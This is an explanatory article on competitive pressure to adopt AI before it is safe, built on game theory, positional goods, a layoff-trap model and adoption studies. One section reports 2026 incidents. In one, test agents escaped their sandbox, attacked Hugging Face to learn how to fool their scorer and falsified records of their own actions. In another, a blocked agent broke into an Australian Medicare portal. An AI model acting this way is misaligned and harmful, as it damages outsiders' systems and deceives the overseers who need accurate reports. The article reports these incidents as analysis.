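# Competitive pressure to adopt risky AI, and how rivals can agree to hold back

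## The problem and why it is compared with doping in sport

Competitive pressure to adopt risky AI pushes a company, army or public agency to use an AI system before it considers the system safe, because its rivals have done so or may soon. The companies that build the systems face the same pressure. Some commentators compare this with doping in sport. An athlete who would rather stay clean may take drugs because the others do, and an international agency has tried since 1999 to stop all athletes from doping at once.

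In an invented example, a medium-sized bank has tried out a program that reads small-business loan applications, fetches tax and credit records, decides whether to lend, and writes to the customer. The trial went well, apart from some refusals that the bank's risk officers could not explain. They ask for a year to build a log of the program's steps and to have a person check each refusal. Two larger banks already answer such applications within the hour. The bank expects to lose customers permanently if it waits, but going ahead now would mean taking a risk that its own officers have advised against.

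Surveys suggest that many managers are in a similar position. In a poll of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems, only 6% fully trusted AI agents with essential processes from end to end, yet 86% said their companies planned to invest more in such agents over the next two years (Fortune, 2025). A cautious firm could give both answers if it kept the agents away from its core business. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* covers a survey whose results are harder to explain as caution, since 72% of respondents would approve agents' critical decisions without being able to review the reasoning. Managers also have their own jobs to think about. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) includes a survey by the consultancy BCG in which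 more than half of those below the chief executive thought that the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of a weak AI strategy.

It is less certain how far ahead the rivals are. The headline figure in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) is for pilots, which may never reach a customer. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised readers to take banks' claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return on it.

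The loan program is an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, with tools and little human direction. The bank is an *adopter* because it uses AI models, and the company that built the underlying model is a *developer*. *Unsafe adoption* means building or using an AI capability without the safeguards its risks require. The loan agent, for example, may be safe only if a person checks its refusals. *Restraint* means delaying, limiting or safeguarding a capability at some competitive disadvantage. The definition includes the disadvantage because rivals need no agreement to adopt a safeguard that doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

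### Two incidents of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrate the risks. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran the models as agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, reached the internet through the same store, and began looking for help on other companies' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform.

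Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. The numbers are approximate because the investigators relied on OpenAI for their data and, for much of the analysis, on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

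An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He was more worried that a future swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could cause catastrophic damage. That is a forecast, and the incident can only make it more or less plausible.

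The other incident happened first but took longer to become public. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that on 18 June OpenAI researchers had used an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. When the agent was repeatedly blocked, it tried other routes and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), since the data were aggregated statistics and included no individual's records.

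Both men objected more strongly to the delay. Government emails set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It wrote to the responsible agency four weeks later, at an address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after that. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quoted a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who said that if a leading developer cannot see in real time what its agents are doing, other organisations that adopt agents should assume that they cannot either, unless they install dedicated monitoring.

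These incidents show that agents can break into outsiders' systems without being asked, and that their developer may take weeks to find out. They apply less directly to the bank, because OpenAI was running internal models without the usual safeguards, and a loan agent built on a public product would have more of them. The incidents also don't show that rivalry caused the lapses. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to training that had reinforced cheating, tasks that seemed impossible, and agents that adopted one another's goals.

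### Two games that rivals may be playing

Whether the bank should wait depends on what its rivals do, and their choice depends on the bank's. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describe this situation. In each, Bank A and Bank B can either adopt now or hold back until their safeguards are ready. The numbers are payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first, and higher is better.

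The *prisoner's dilemma* looks like this:

| | B holds back | B adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A earns 3 by holding back and 4 by adopting. If B adopts, A earns 1 by holding back and 2 by adopting. Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by adopting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 by holding back. This is an *adoption trap*: each rival gains by adopting, but all are worse off when all adopt. A promise to hold back does not solve the problem, because each bank gains 1 by breaking it. A penalty does if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than 1.

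In the *assurance game* only the payoffs for adopting alone and for joint restraint change places:

| | B holds back | B adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A adopts now** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each bank likes joint restraint best, perhaps because one bank's scandal would frighten customers away from all banks, or because a short lead is not worth the risk of a serious failure. Each bank does what it expects the other to do. Joint restraint and joint adoption are therefore both stable, and which of them occurs depends on what the banks believe about each other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back then earns A an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and adopting earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half.

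The two games call for different remedies. In the assurance game, it may be enough to let rivals see what the others are doing, for example through inspections. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections achieve nothing unless they lead to penalties. The exaggerated claims that Alexander and Xiao warned about are also more harmful in the assurance game. They can push *p* below one half, so that banks that would all have preferred to wait adopt because they misjudge one another.

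It is hard to tell which game the rivals are in. After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That explanation fits the assurance game at least as well, since a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would race even if it had the assurance. Public calls for restraint don't show which game it is, because a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to hold back. Martin also noted that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason to keep going even if they sincerely want to slow down.

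Rivals may also want different things. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will adopt the risky AI whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will adopt too. One company determined to adopt can therefore push competitors who would otherwise have held back to do the same, at least if it is large enough to take their customers.

### How the anti-doping system works

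Sport has built a system to deal with this problem. Governments and the Olympic movement founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 and share the cost of running it. WADA maintains the World Anti-Doping Code, a common rulebook in force since 2004. International sports federations and national anti-doping organisations sign the Code, do most of the testing and bring most of the cases.

WADA also publishes the Prohibited List of substances and methods, which it updates at least once a year. Some bans apply at all times and others only during competition. Athletes with a medical need can apply for an exemption.

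Officials collect urine or blood at events and, without warning, at athletes' homes and training grounds. Top athletes must say in advance where a tester can find them for one hour each day. Each sample goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. A WADA-accredited laboratory analyses the A sample, and if it finds a banned substance, the athlete can ask for analysis of the B sample. If the B sample does not confirm the result, the positive test no longer counts.

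Athletes are responsible for whatever is in their bodies, however it got there, although their degree of fault affects the penalty. They have a right to a hearing and can appeal. International appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. Intentional use of a serious drug such as a steroid usually leads to a four-year ban and the loss of results achieved with it.

### Likeness and differences

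A pseudonymous blogger, Notes from the Apocalypse (2026), in *AI, Baseball And Cowards*, compared AI companies to baseball players of the steroid era, none of whom could stop alone because "stopping meant losing". The blogger writes that the league then stepped in and solved the problem, but doping continued. In 2013, about a decade after testing began, Major League Baseball suspended more than a dozen players over drugs linked to a single Florida clinic.

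Competitive pressure to adopt risky AI resembles doping in three ways. First, rewards are relative, since an athlete wins by being faster than the others and a bank keeps its customers by being quicker than other banks. Economists call a high rank of this kind a positional good. Second, the harm is shared. If everyone dopes, the order of finish may hardly change while everyone's health suffers, and if every bank skips the same safeguard, none gains a lead and all carry the risk. Third, the violation is hidden, although this similarity is only partial. Athletes conceal their drug use, whereas firms advertise their use of AI and may even overstate it, but rivals and customers cannot see whether the safeguards are in place.

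AI also has large benefits for the public, such as quicker loan decisions and new medicines, whereas a drug that makes every cyclist slightly faster has none. Amodei, who sells the technology, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, still wrote of "significant opportunities" in AI agents alongside the risks. Banning agents outright, as the Prohibited List bans steroids, would therefore take large benefits away from people who are not competing.

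AI also harms outsiders, whereas doping mainly hurts the athletes who take the drugs and the rivals they cheat. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no part in OpenAI's tests, and an applicant whom a loan agent wrongly refuses has no part in the rivalry between banks. The payoff tables leave out these outsiders. If both banks profited from adopting while borrowers bore the losses, the banks would face no dilemma and have no reason to agree on restraint, but the borrowers would still need protection.

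Finally, sport has federations that run the contests and decide who may enter them, and a banned athlete has few other places to win anything as prestigious. Nobody controls entry to the world market for AI, let alone to the rivalry between states. A national regulator can keep an unsafe loan agent out of its own country's banks, but it cannot keep it out of banks or armies abroad. The last step in Amodei's plan for slowing development is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he proposes it only "to the extent this is possible".

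## How a rival's adoption changes the value of holding back

The payoff tables for the two banks were based on the assumption that a bank gains by adopting while its rival waits, but they didn't specify the source of the gain. A loan agent may make the bank better at lending, in which case it would pay for itself even if the bank had no competitors. Or it may only move customers from one bank to another. Once every bank has a loan agent, any improvement in lending remains, but no bank has taken customers from the others. Since the 1970s, economists have studied advantages that disappear when everyone has them, mostly in connection with houses, schools and jobs.

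### Goods that lose value when others have them

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional good* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He distinguished the material economy, in which better technology lets firms produce more for everyone, from the positional economy of things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. His examples include old-master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Hirsch never gave a short definition, but in *What is a positional good?* (2025), Tyssedal reconstructs one from the book, defining a positional good as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and unless its quality falls.

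When more people want such a good than can have it, it goes to those who rank highest in something else. The richest bidders get the house by the sea, and the best-qualified applicants get the top jobs. If all the applicants study for two more years, they all spend that time, but no more of them get the jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd standing on tiptoe, and Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) takes its title from that image.

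Hirsch described such competition as zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain only what another loses. Tyssedal points out that this is not quite right for goods whose supply is only nearly fixed. The same applies to the banks. The number of small businesses looking for a loan hardly changes within a month, so a bank that answers within the hour wins customers mainly from slower banks. Over several years, quicker loans may lead more businesses to borrow, so banks can gain customers without taking them from each other.

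The American economist Robert Frank shifted the emphasis from supply to comparison, calling a good positional if its value to the holder depends heavily on what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asked readers to choose between a house of 4,000 square feet when everyone else has 6,000 and one of 3,000 square feet when everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reported, choose the smaller house. But most prefer four weeks of holiday when others have six to two weeks when others have one. People therefore tend to work too much and spend too much on housing as they try to get ahead of each other, although no one gets ahead when everyone buys a bigger house.

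Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put similar questions about income to 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health, in a study published in 1998. Respondents could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same. About half chose the lower income and the higher rank. Respondents cared much less about rank when the question was about holidays. The choices were hypothetical, and all the respondents came from one university.

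Frank's theory doesn't depend on envy, so it can apply to companies even though they feel none and a survey of this kind has little direct bearing on them. A family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a worse school, and a country with fewer weapons than its rival may lose its independence. Similarly, a slow bank loses customers however its managers feel about being slow. A *positional externality* is the loss that one competitor's gain in rank imposes on the others.

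Frank also explained why such competition distorts spending. Countries enter an arms race only if falling behind in weapons hurts them more than falling behind in consumption. If both hurt equally, each extra missile would lose a country as much rank in consumption as it gained in weapons. Competition therefore moves money from things in which rank matters less to things in which it matters more. Rank can matter more in some things partly because they are easier to see. Frank, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), observed that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. Similarly, customers can see how fast a bank answers but not whether it keeps a log of its loan agent's steps. This suggests that competition will take money from safeguards in particular, and that it would take less if customers could compare safeguards as easily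 as speed.

### Hockey helmets and the smallest useful group

The economist Thomas Schelling began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a *Newsweek* report on a professional hockey player who had suffered a brain injury. Another player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Frank returned to the example in his 2011 book, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *The Darwin Economy*. Skating without a helmet gives a player a small edge, perhaps because he sees and hears better, but if nobody wears one, no player has that edge and all of them are in more danger.

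According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's evidence was weaker, and some of the players he quoted had motives other than winning, such as vanity and fear of ridicule. A rule helps with those motives too, because, as he noted, nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a helmet that his league requires. A chief executive whose managers would want him to resign over a weak AI strategy might also find it easier to wait if a rule made everyone wait.

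A reviewer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, had no objection to the helmet rule, because players are free to join a league that has one. A government rule on AI needs a different justification. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, a 2004 lecture, Frank used John Stuart Mill's test, under which the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He argued that many positional externalities pass it because they impose large economic costs, not just bad feelings. That reading of the test seems too generous, because a bank that wins customers with cheaper loans also imposes a large cost on its rivals, and few people would want to forbid it.

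Schelling's more lasting contribution was a diagram for analysing such choices among any number of people. Each person has two options, here holding back or adopting. The horizontal axis shows how many of the others hold back. One curve shows what a person earns by holding back, and another what they earn by adopting. In the many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, both curves rise to the right, because everyone does better the more others hold back. The curve for adopting is higher throughout, so each person prefers to adopt whatever the others do. But the right-hand end of the curve for holding back is above the left-hand end of the curve for adopting, so everyone would earn more if all held back than if all adopted.

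The diagram also shows how many people have to hold back before doing so is worthwhile, a number Schelling called *k*. It is the size of the smallest group whose members earn more by holding back together than they would if everybody adopted, even though everyone else adopts. The group does not need everyone to join, but it needs some way to keep its members, because outsiders earn more still and any member could earn more by leaving.

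Outsiders affect *k* differently in different cases. Schelling compared whalers who limit their catch with shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse. If enough other vessels hunt without limit, restraint is not worthwhile for the whalers, however many of them join in. The lighthouse is worth its cost to the shipowners once enough of them contribute, even if many others use the light for free. Banks that share the cost of testing loan agents resemble the shipowners. Developers who fear that any one company could release a catastrophically dangerous system are closer to the whalers, because one or two outsiders could undo what the rest achieve.

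The curves can also cross, as in an assurance game with many players, so that the better choice depends on how many others hold back. Once a large enough group holds back to reach the crossing point, everyone else has reason to join them, even without a penalty. Schelling's example was carrying a weapon, which a person may want to do only if others are armed. When weapons are hidden, people can't tell how many others are armed, and he suggested that reliable weapons checks could help even where a ban was impossible.

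### A model with three cases

Rank-seeking can produce useful work as well as waste. Slate's *Libertarians with antlers* (2011), a review of Frank's book, contrasts competition that leads to cheaper computer memory with competition that leads to designer luggage, and notes that many products offer both usefulness and status. A critic at the Cato Institute quoted Frank's remark that a slightly better chief executive can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a large organisation's annual profit. If so, a contest for talent creates value as well as moving it around. Frank accepts the general point in a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, where he says that sharper eyesight helps a single hawk and, as it spreads, hawks as a species. Kashdan and Klein's *Assume the Positional* (2006) objects instead to his remedy, arguing that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that he overstates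 the case for government action.

Whether AI is more like computer memory or more like luggage depends on amounts, which a small model can make explicit. Suppose that each of *N* identical rivals either adopts an AI system or holds back. If nobody adopts, each earns 0. Adoption has three effects:

- *r* is the net real benefit to the adopter, such as lower costs, after the price of the system.
- *p* is the gain that a lone adopter takes from rivals who have not adopted, such as their customers. (In the assurance game *p* was a probability, but here it is an amount.)
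- *h* is the harm that each adoption does to every rival, the adopter included. It may be an average over outcomes, such as a small chance of a scandal that damages confidence in all banks.

For simplicity, each adopter takes the same amount, *p*/(*N* − 1), from each rival that holds back. A lone adopter therefore gains *p* from its rivals, and the last rival to hold back loses *p* to the others until it adopts. The private gain from adopting is *r* + *p* − *h*, however many rivals have already adopted. If all adopt, no one is left to take customers from, and each rival suffers the harm from all *N* adoptions, so each earns *r* − *Nh*. The rivals are in an adoption trap if *r* + *p* is greater than *h* while *r* is less than *Nh*.

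With five rivals, three sets of invented numbers give these results:

| | *r* | *p* | *h* | Private gain from adopting | Each rival's payoff if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doping-like** | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| **Productive AI** | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1 |
| **Hazardous AI** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The doping-like technology has no real benefit. It costs money and damages health, and rivals use it only to take something from one another, so a working ban would leave each of them 3.5 better off. Hazardous AI is useful, but five adoptions together harm each rival more than its own system helps it, so a ban would leave each rival 3 better off.

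With productive AI, by contrast, restraint hurts the rivals themselves, since each earns 1 if all adopt and 0 if all hold back. The private gain from adopting is larger than in the other two cases, so the competition would look at least as intense. A manager who says that the bank must adopt because its competitors have may be describing a trap or a healthy market. We can't tell which from the pressure alone, because *p* affects whether rivals adopt but not what they earn once all have adopted.

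Productive and hazardous AI differ only in *h*. With five rivals and a benefit of 2, the trap begins when *h* exceeds 0.4, so two people who agree about a system's benefits and the pressure to adopt it can still disagree about restraint because one estimates *h* at 0.2 and the other at 1. For new AI systems, *h* is also the hardest of the three amounts to estimate, since it may consist largely of accidents that have not happened yet. Adding rivals can also create a trap. With *h* at 0.2, productive AI becomes one once there are more than ten rivals, provided that each adoption still does the same harm to each of them.

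The contest for customers is the root of the problem in the doping-like case, where the gain from adopting would be −1.5 without *p* and nobody would adopt. With hazardous AI, removing *p* would reduce the gain from 4 to 1, and everyone would still adopt. This is because each adopter receives the whole benefit of its own system and bears only a fifth of the harm, as a factory does when it pollutes a river it shares with others. Less competition for customers would reduce the penalty needed to deter adoption of hazardous AI, but would not be enough to prevent it.

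Schelling's *k* is the smallest number of rivals who are better off holding back together, even if the rest adopt, than if everyone adopted. In the model, *k* is four for hazardous AI. If four rivals hold back and one adopts, each of the four loses 1.75, less than the 3 each would lose if all five adopted. If only three hold back, each of them loses 3.5. When four hold back, the lone adopter earns 4, so it will not join them unless someone forces it to. In the doping-like case *k* is three, and with productive AI no group of any size gains by holding back.

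Rivals can also choose between safe and unsafe adoption. Suppose that a safeguard for the hazardous AI reduces the benefit from 2 to 1.5 and the harm from 1 to 0.2. If all five adopt with the safeguard, each earns 0.5, better than under a ban and much better than under unsafe adoption. A rival that drops the safeguard regains 0.5 in benefit but adds 0.8 to the harm it suffers itself. It gains overall only if its extra speed lets it take customers worth more than 0.3 from the others, so here the contest for customers determines whether any rival wants to drop the safeguard.

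The model treats all rivals alike, but in practice some expect to win. If the leader in the hazardous case could keep customers worth 4 even after everyone had adopted, it would earn 1 from the race and nothing from a ban. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins found similarly that the consumer spending arrangement with the greatest total welfare can leave the rich worse off than the contest for status did. The model also has rivals decide only once, whereas models of AI development races let them take account of one another's progress.

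### Customers and outsiders

So far the calculation has covered only the rivals. Let *b* be the benefit each adoption brings to customers, and *e* the harm it does to everyone else. If every rival adopts, the total value per adopter is then *r* − *Nh* + *b* − *e*. Adding these terms treats a loss to a refused borrower as equal to a gain of the same size for a satisfied one, which is a moral judgement.

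Counting harm to outsiders or benefits to customers can change whether holding back is better overall. Productive AI gives each rival 1, but if each adoption also does outsiders 1.5 worth of harm and brings customers nothing, the total is −0.5 per rival. Restraint would then have to come from a government, as with banks that profit at their borrowers' expense. If hazardous AI instead brings customers a benefit of 4 per adoption and does outsiders no harm, universal adoption has a total value of 1 per rival, although each rival loses 3. The rivals would then want an agreement to hold back, even though it would leave the public worse off.

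Competition can make a useful technology look like a trap. Farnam Street reproduces Frank's summary of Adam Smith's argument that producers introduce a cheaper method to win customers, rivals copy it, prices fall, and consumers end up with most of the benefit. A bank may therefore find after a few years that its loan agent has added nothing to its profits. Part of the benefit has moved from *r* to *b*. Anyone who looked only at the banks' profits might conclude that they had all wasted their money, even though borrowers were paying less for loans.

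### Layoffs as a trap for adopters

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a trap for companies that replace staff with AI. The AI works as intended, without accidents or security failures, but the workers it replaces have less money to spend, so all the companies lose sales.

The model has several identical firms in one sector. They each decide simultaneously, and only once, what share of their tasks to hand over to AI. The AI does each task as well as a worker and at lower cost, but each additional task is harder to integrate than the last. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the sector's products, while the firms' owners buy none of them. New jobs or benefits replace part of the income that dismissed workers lose. The firms sell at a common price, so a fall in demand affects them all equally, and they can all foresee it.

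Suppose that in a sector of *N* firms, automating one task saves a firm *s* but reduces spending in the sector by *ℓ*. The firm keeps all of *s* but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales, because its rivals bear the rest. It therefore automates more than the firms would choose if they decided together. As in the prisoner's dilemma, its best choice does not depend on what the others do, so foreseeing the outcome does not help. If integration is free and *s* lies between *ℓ*/*N* and *ℓ*, every firm replaces its entire workforce and all earn less than if none had done so. In the terms of the earlier model, *r* is *s*, *h* is *ℓ*/*N*, and *p* is zero.

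When integration is costly, the result is less extreme. In one of the paper's examples, seven firms can use an AI that costs 30% of a worker's wage. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and 30% of lost income is recovered elsewhere. Each firm then automates 65% of its tasks, although both firms and workers would be better off at 35%, the level that maximizes profits. But the firms still earn slightly more at 65% than they would under a complete ban on automation.

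More competition widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them. A monopolist would stop automating at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Better AI also widens the gap. If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm also hopes to gain market share by automating ahead of the others, which brings *p* into the model. When they all do this, their shares stay the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

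They tested six remedies. For the same seven firms, their formulas give the following results:

| Remedy | What it changes for a firm | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Raises sales by the same amount whatever the firm does | 65% |
| Tax on profits | Reduces all profits in the same proportion | 65% |
| Giving workers all the profits | Returns some of the lost spending to the sector | 61% |
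| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 60% | Reduces the sales lost with each layoff | 67%, but the best level rises to 50% |
| Agreement among six of the seven | Makes members count one another's losses | 40% for members, 65% for the seventh |
| Tax on each automated task, at 30% of the wage | Charges the firm for its rivals' losses | 35% |

Only the tax on automated tasks closes the gap. Basic income and the profits tax fail because they don't change whether a firm gains by automating one more task instead of keeping the worker. Even an agreement among all seven firms would be unstable, because each could gain by automating more than it had promised, and the others could not easily observe it. A tax authority, unlike rival firms, can demand payroll and purchasing records. The paper acknowledges that if only one country taxed automation, firms might automate abroad instead.

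Whether firms harm themselves by replacing workers with AI depends on how much those workers used to spend in the sector. Bank employees spend only a small part of their pay on banking, so a bank that dismisses them does little damage to other banks. Shops, landlords and other outsiders lose most of the spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with one sector therefore understates the total damage, because layoffs in each sector reduce sales in all the others. That is plausible, but if most of the loss falls outside a sector, the firms in it have less reason to hold back. The extreme case, in which all firms replace everyone and regret it, also becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper. If AI cost nothing, firms would save the whole wage, and the sector could not lose more than that in sales, because workers cannot have spent more than their wages there.

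The effect can also reverse. If dismissed workers moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to demand, and competing firms would automate too slowly. The authors think this unlikely in the near term, because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of income. They also concede that their welfare measure understates consumers' gains when AI raises output and prices fall.

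No data yet show that the trap exists. Its distinctive sign would be falling profits in sectors with mass layoffs, since cheaper production normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that layoffs had not reached the necessary scale, and said their result identified a structural vulnerability, not a crisis. They suggested looking for the trap in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where regulatory reporting makes AI use and its effect on revenue unusually easy to track.

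## Evidence that competition pushes firms to adopt AI and cut safety

In the models, a rival's adoption can push a firm to adopt AI before it is ready and to drop safeguards that it would otherwise keep. Whether each effect happens in practice is a separate question, because a firm can follow its rivals into a technology without dropping safeguards. For example, a bank could rush out a loan agent and still have a person check every refusal, and a bank with no competitors could skip that check to save money.

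### Rivals' adoption as a cause

Firms in one industry often adopt a technology at about the same time. They may be responding to their rivals, or each may be responding separately to the same news, such as the release of a better model. To tell which, a researcher would have to find firms whose rivals adopted for an outside reason, such as a regulator approving AI loan agents in one region before another, and check whether those firms adopted sooner than similar firms elsewhere.

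Opinion surveys don't allow that comparison. The answers about resignation in BCG's survey show that managers expect to be punished for falling behind, but not that this fear changed what any company did. Managers may also cite competitors to justify a purchase they wanted for other reasons.

Some companies now order their staff to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, mention that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. They say such orders rely on the large payoffs that industry leaders publicly promise. Those promises could persuade even a firm with no rivals, so the orders don't by themselves show competitive pressure.

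Their own study followed one such order at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after, then subtract the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

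Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI explains only part of the increase. The main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The order itself had little direct effect. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

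The increase doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, as a target like this tempts them to do, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers also worked only about one more day a month. He and colleagues add that none of their checks measures what the extra code was worth. Meanwhile, the company's spending on one of its AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

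### Extra code and the competition for users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what becomes of the extra code. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and compares AI users with similar developers before and after adoption. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, and the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. The gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports increases of 50% for projects and 30% for releases. In four app marketplaces, the paper found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

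Positional effort, with developers writing more and more code for the same audience, could explain only the last step. One developer's release does not prevent another's, so rivalry cannot explain why so much more coding led to only 30% more releases. But users' time is limited, and if new apps only take it from existing ones, developers are competing for shares of a fixed total.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the weaker growth in releases to human bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra AI effort would achieve nothing without extra human effort. In a standard production function with an elasticity of 0.25 and, for illustration, equal weights on the two inputs, 180% more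 AI effort increases output by only 24% if human effort stays the same, and no amount of AI effort could increase it by more than 26%.

The flat usage has other possible explanations. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. AI may have improved existing apps without making people spend longer on them, and marketplaces do not record software that companies write for their own use. Data on individual apps could help to decide between these explanations. If the effort is positional, adopters' apps should gain users at the expense of other apps, whereas poor new apps would gain few users.

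Both studies measure the effects of adoption, not firms' reasons for adopting. If the effort turns out to be positional, the studies would show that the race is wasteful, but not that a rival's adoption started it.

### Fewer human checks

Human code review became less common at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

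AI developers show a similar pattern in their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. The human review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to the effect of AI itself. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, and it later dropped below 30%.

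Both results could have occurred without competition. At the software company, the work outgrew what reviewers could handle after the company set an internal target and AI tools spread. A monopolist with the same target could have had the same problem. Competition may well encourage companies to set such targets, but that link still needs evidence. The harm is also uncertain. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later reversed, or in fixes after approval. Those measures would miss the rare, serious faults that human review is partly meant to catch.

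### What developers have written about their rivals

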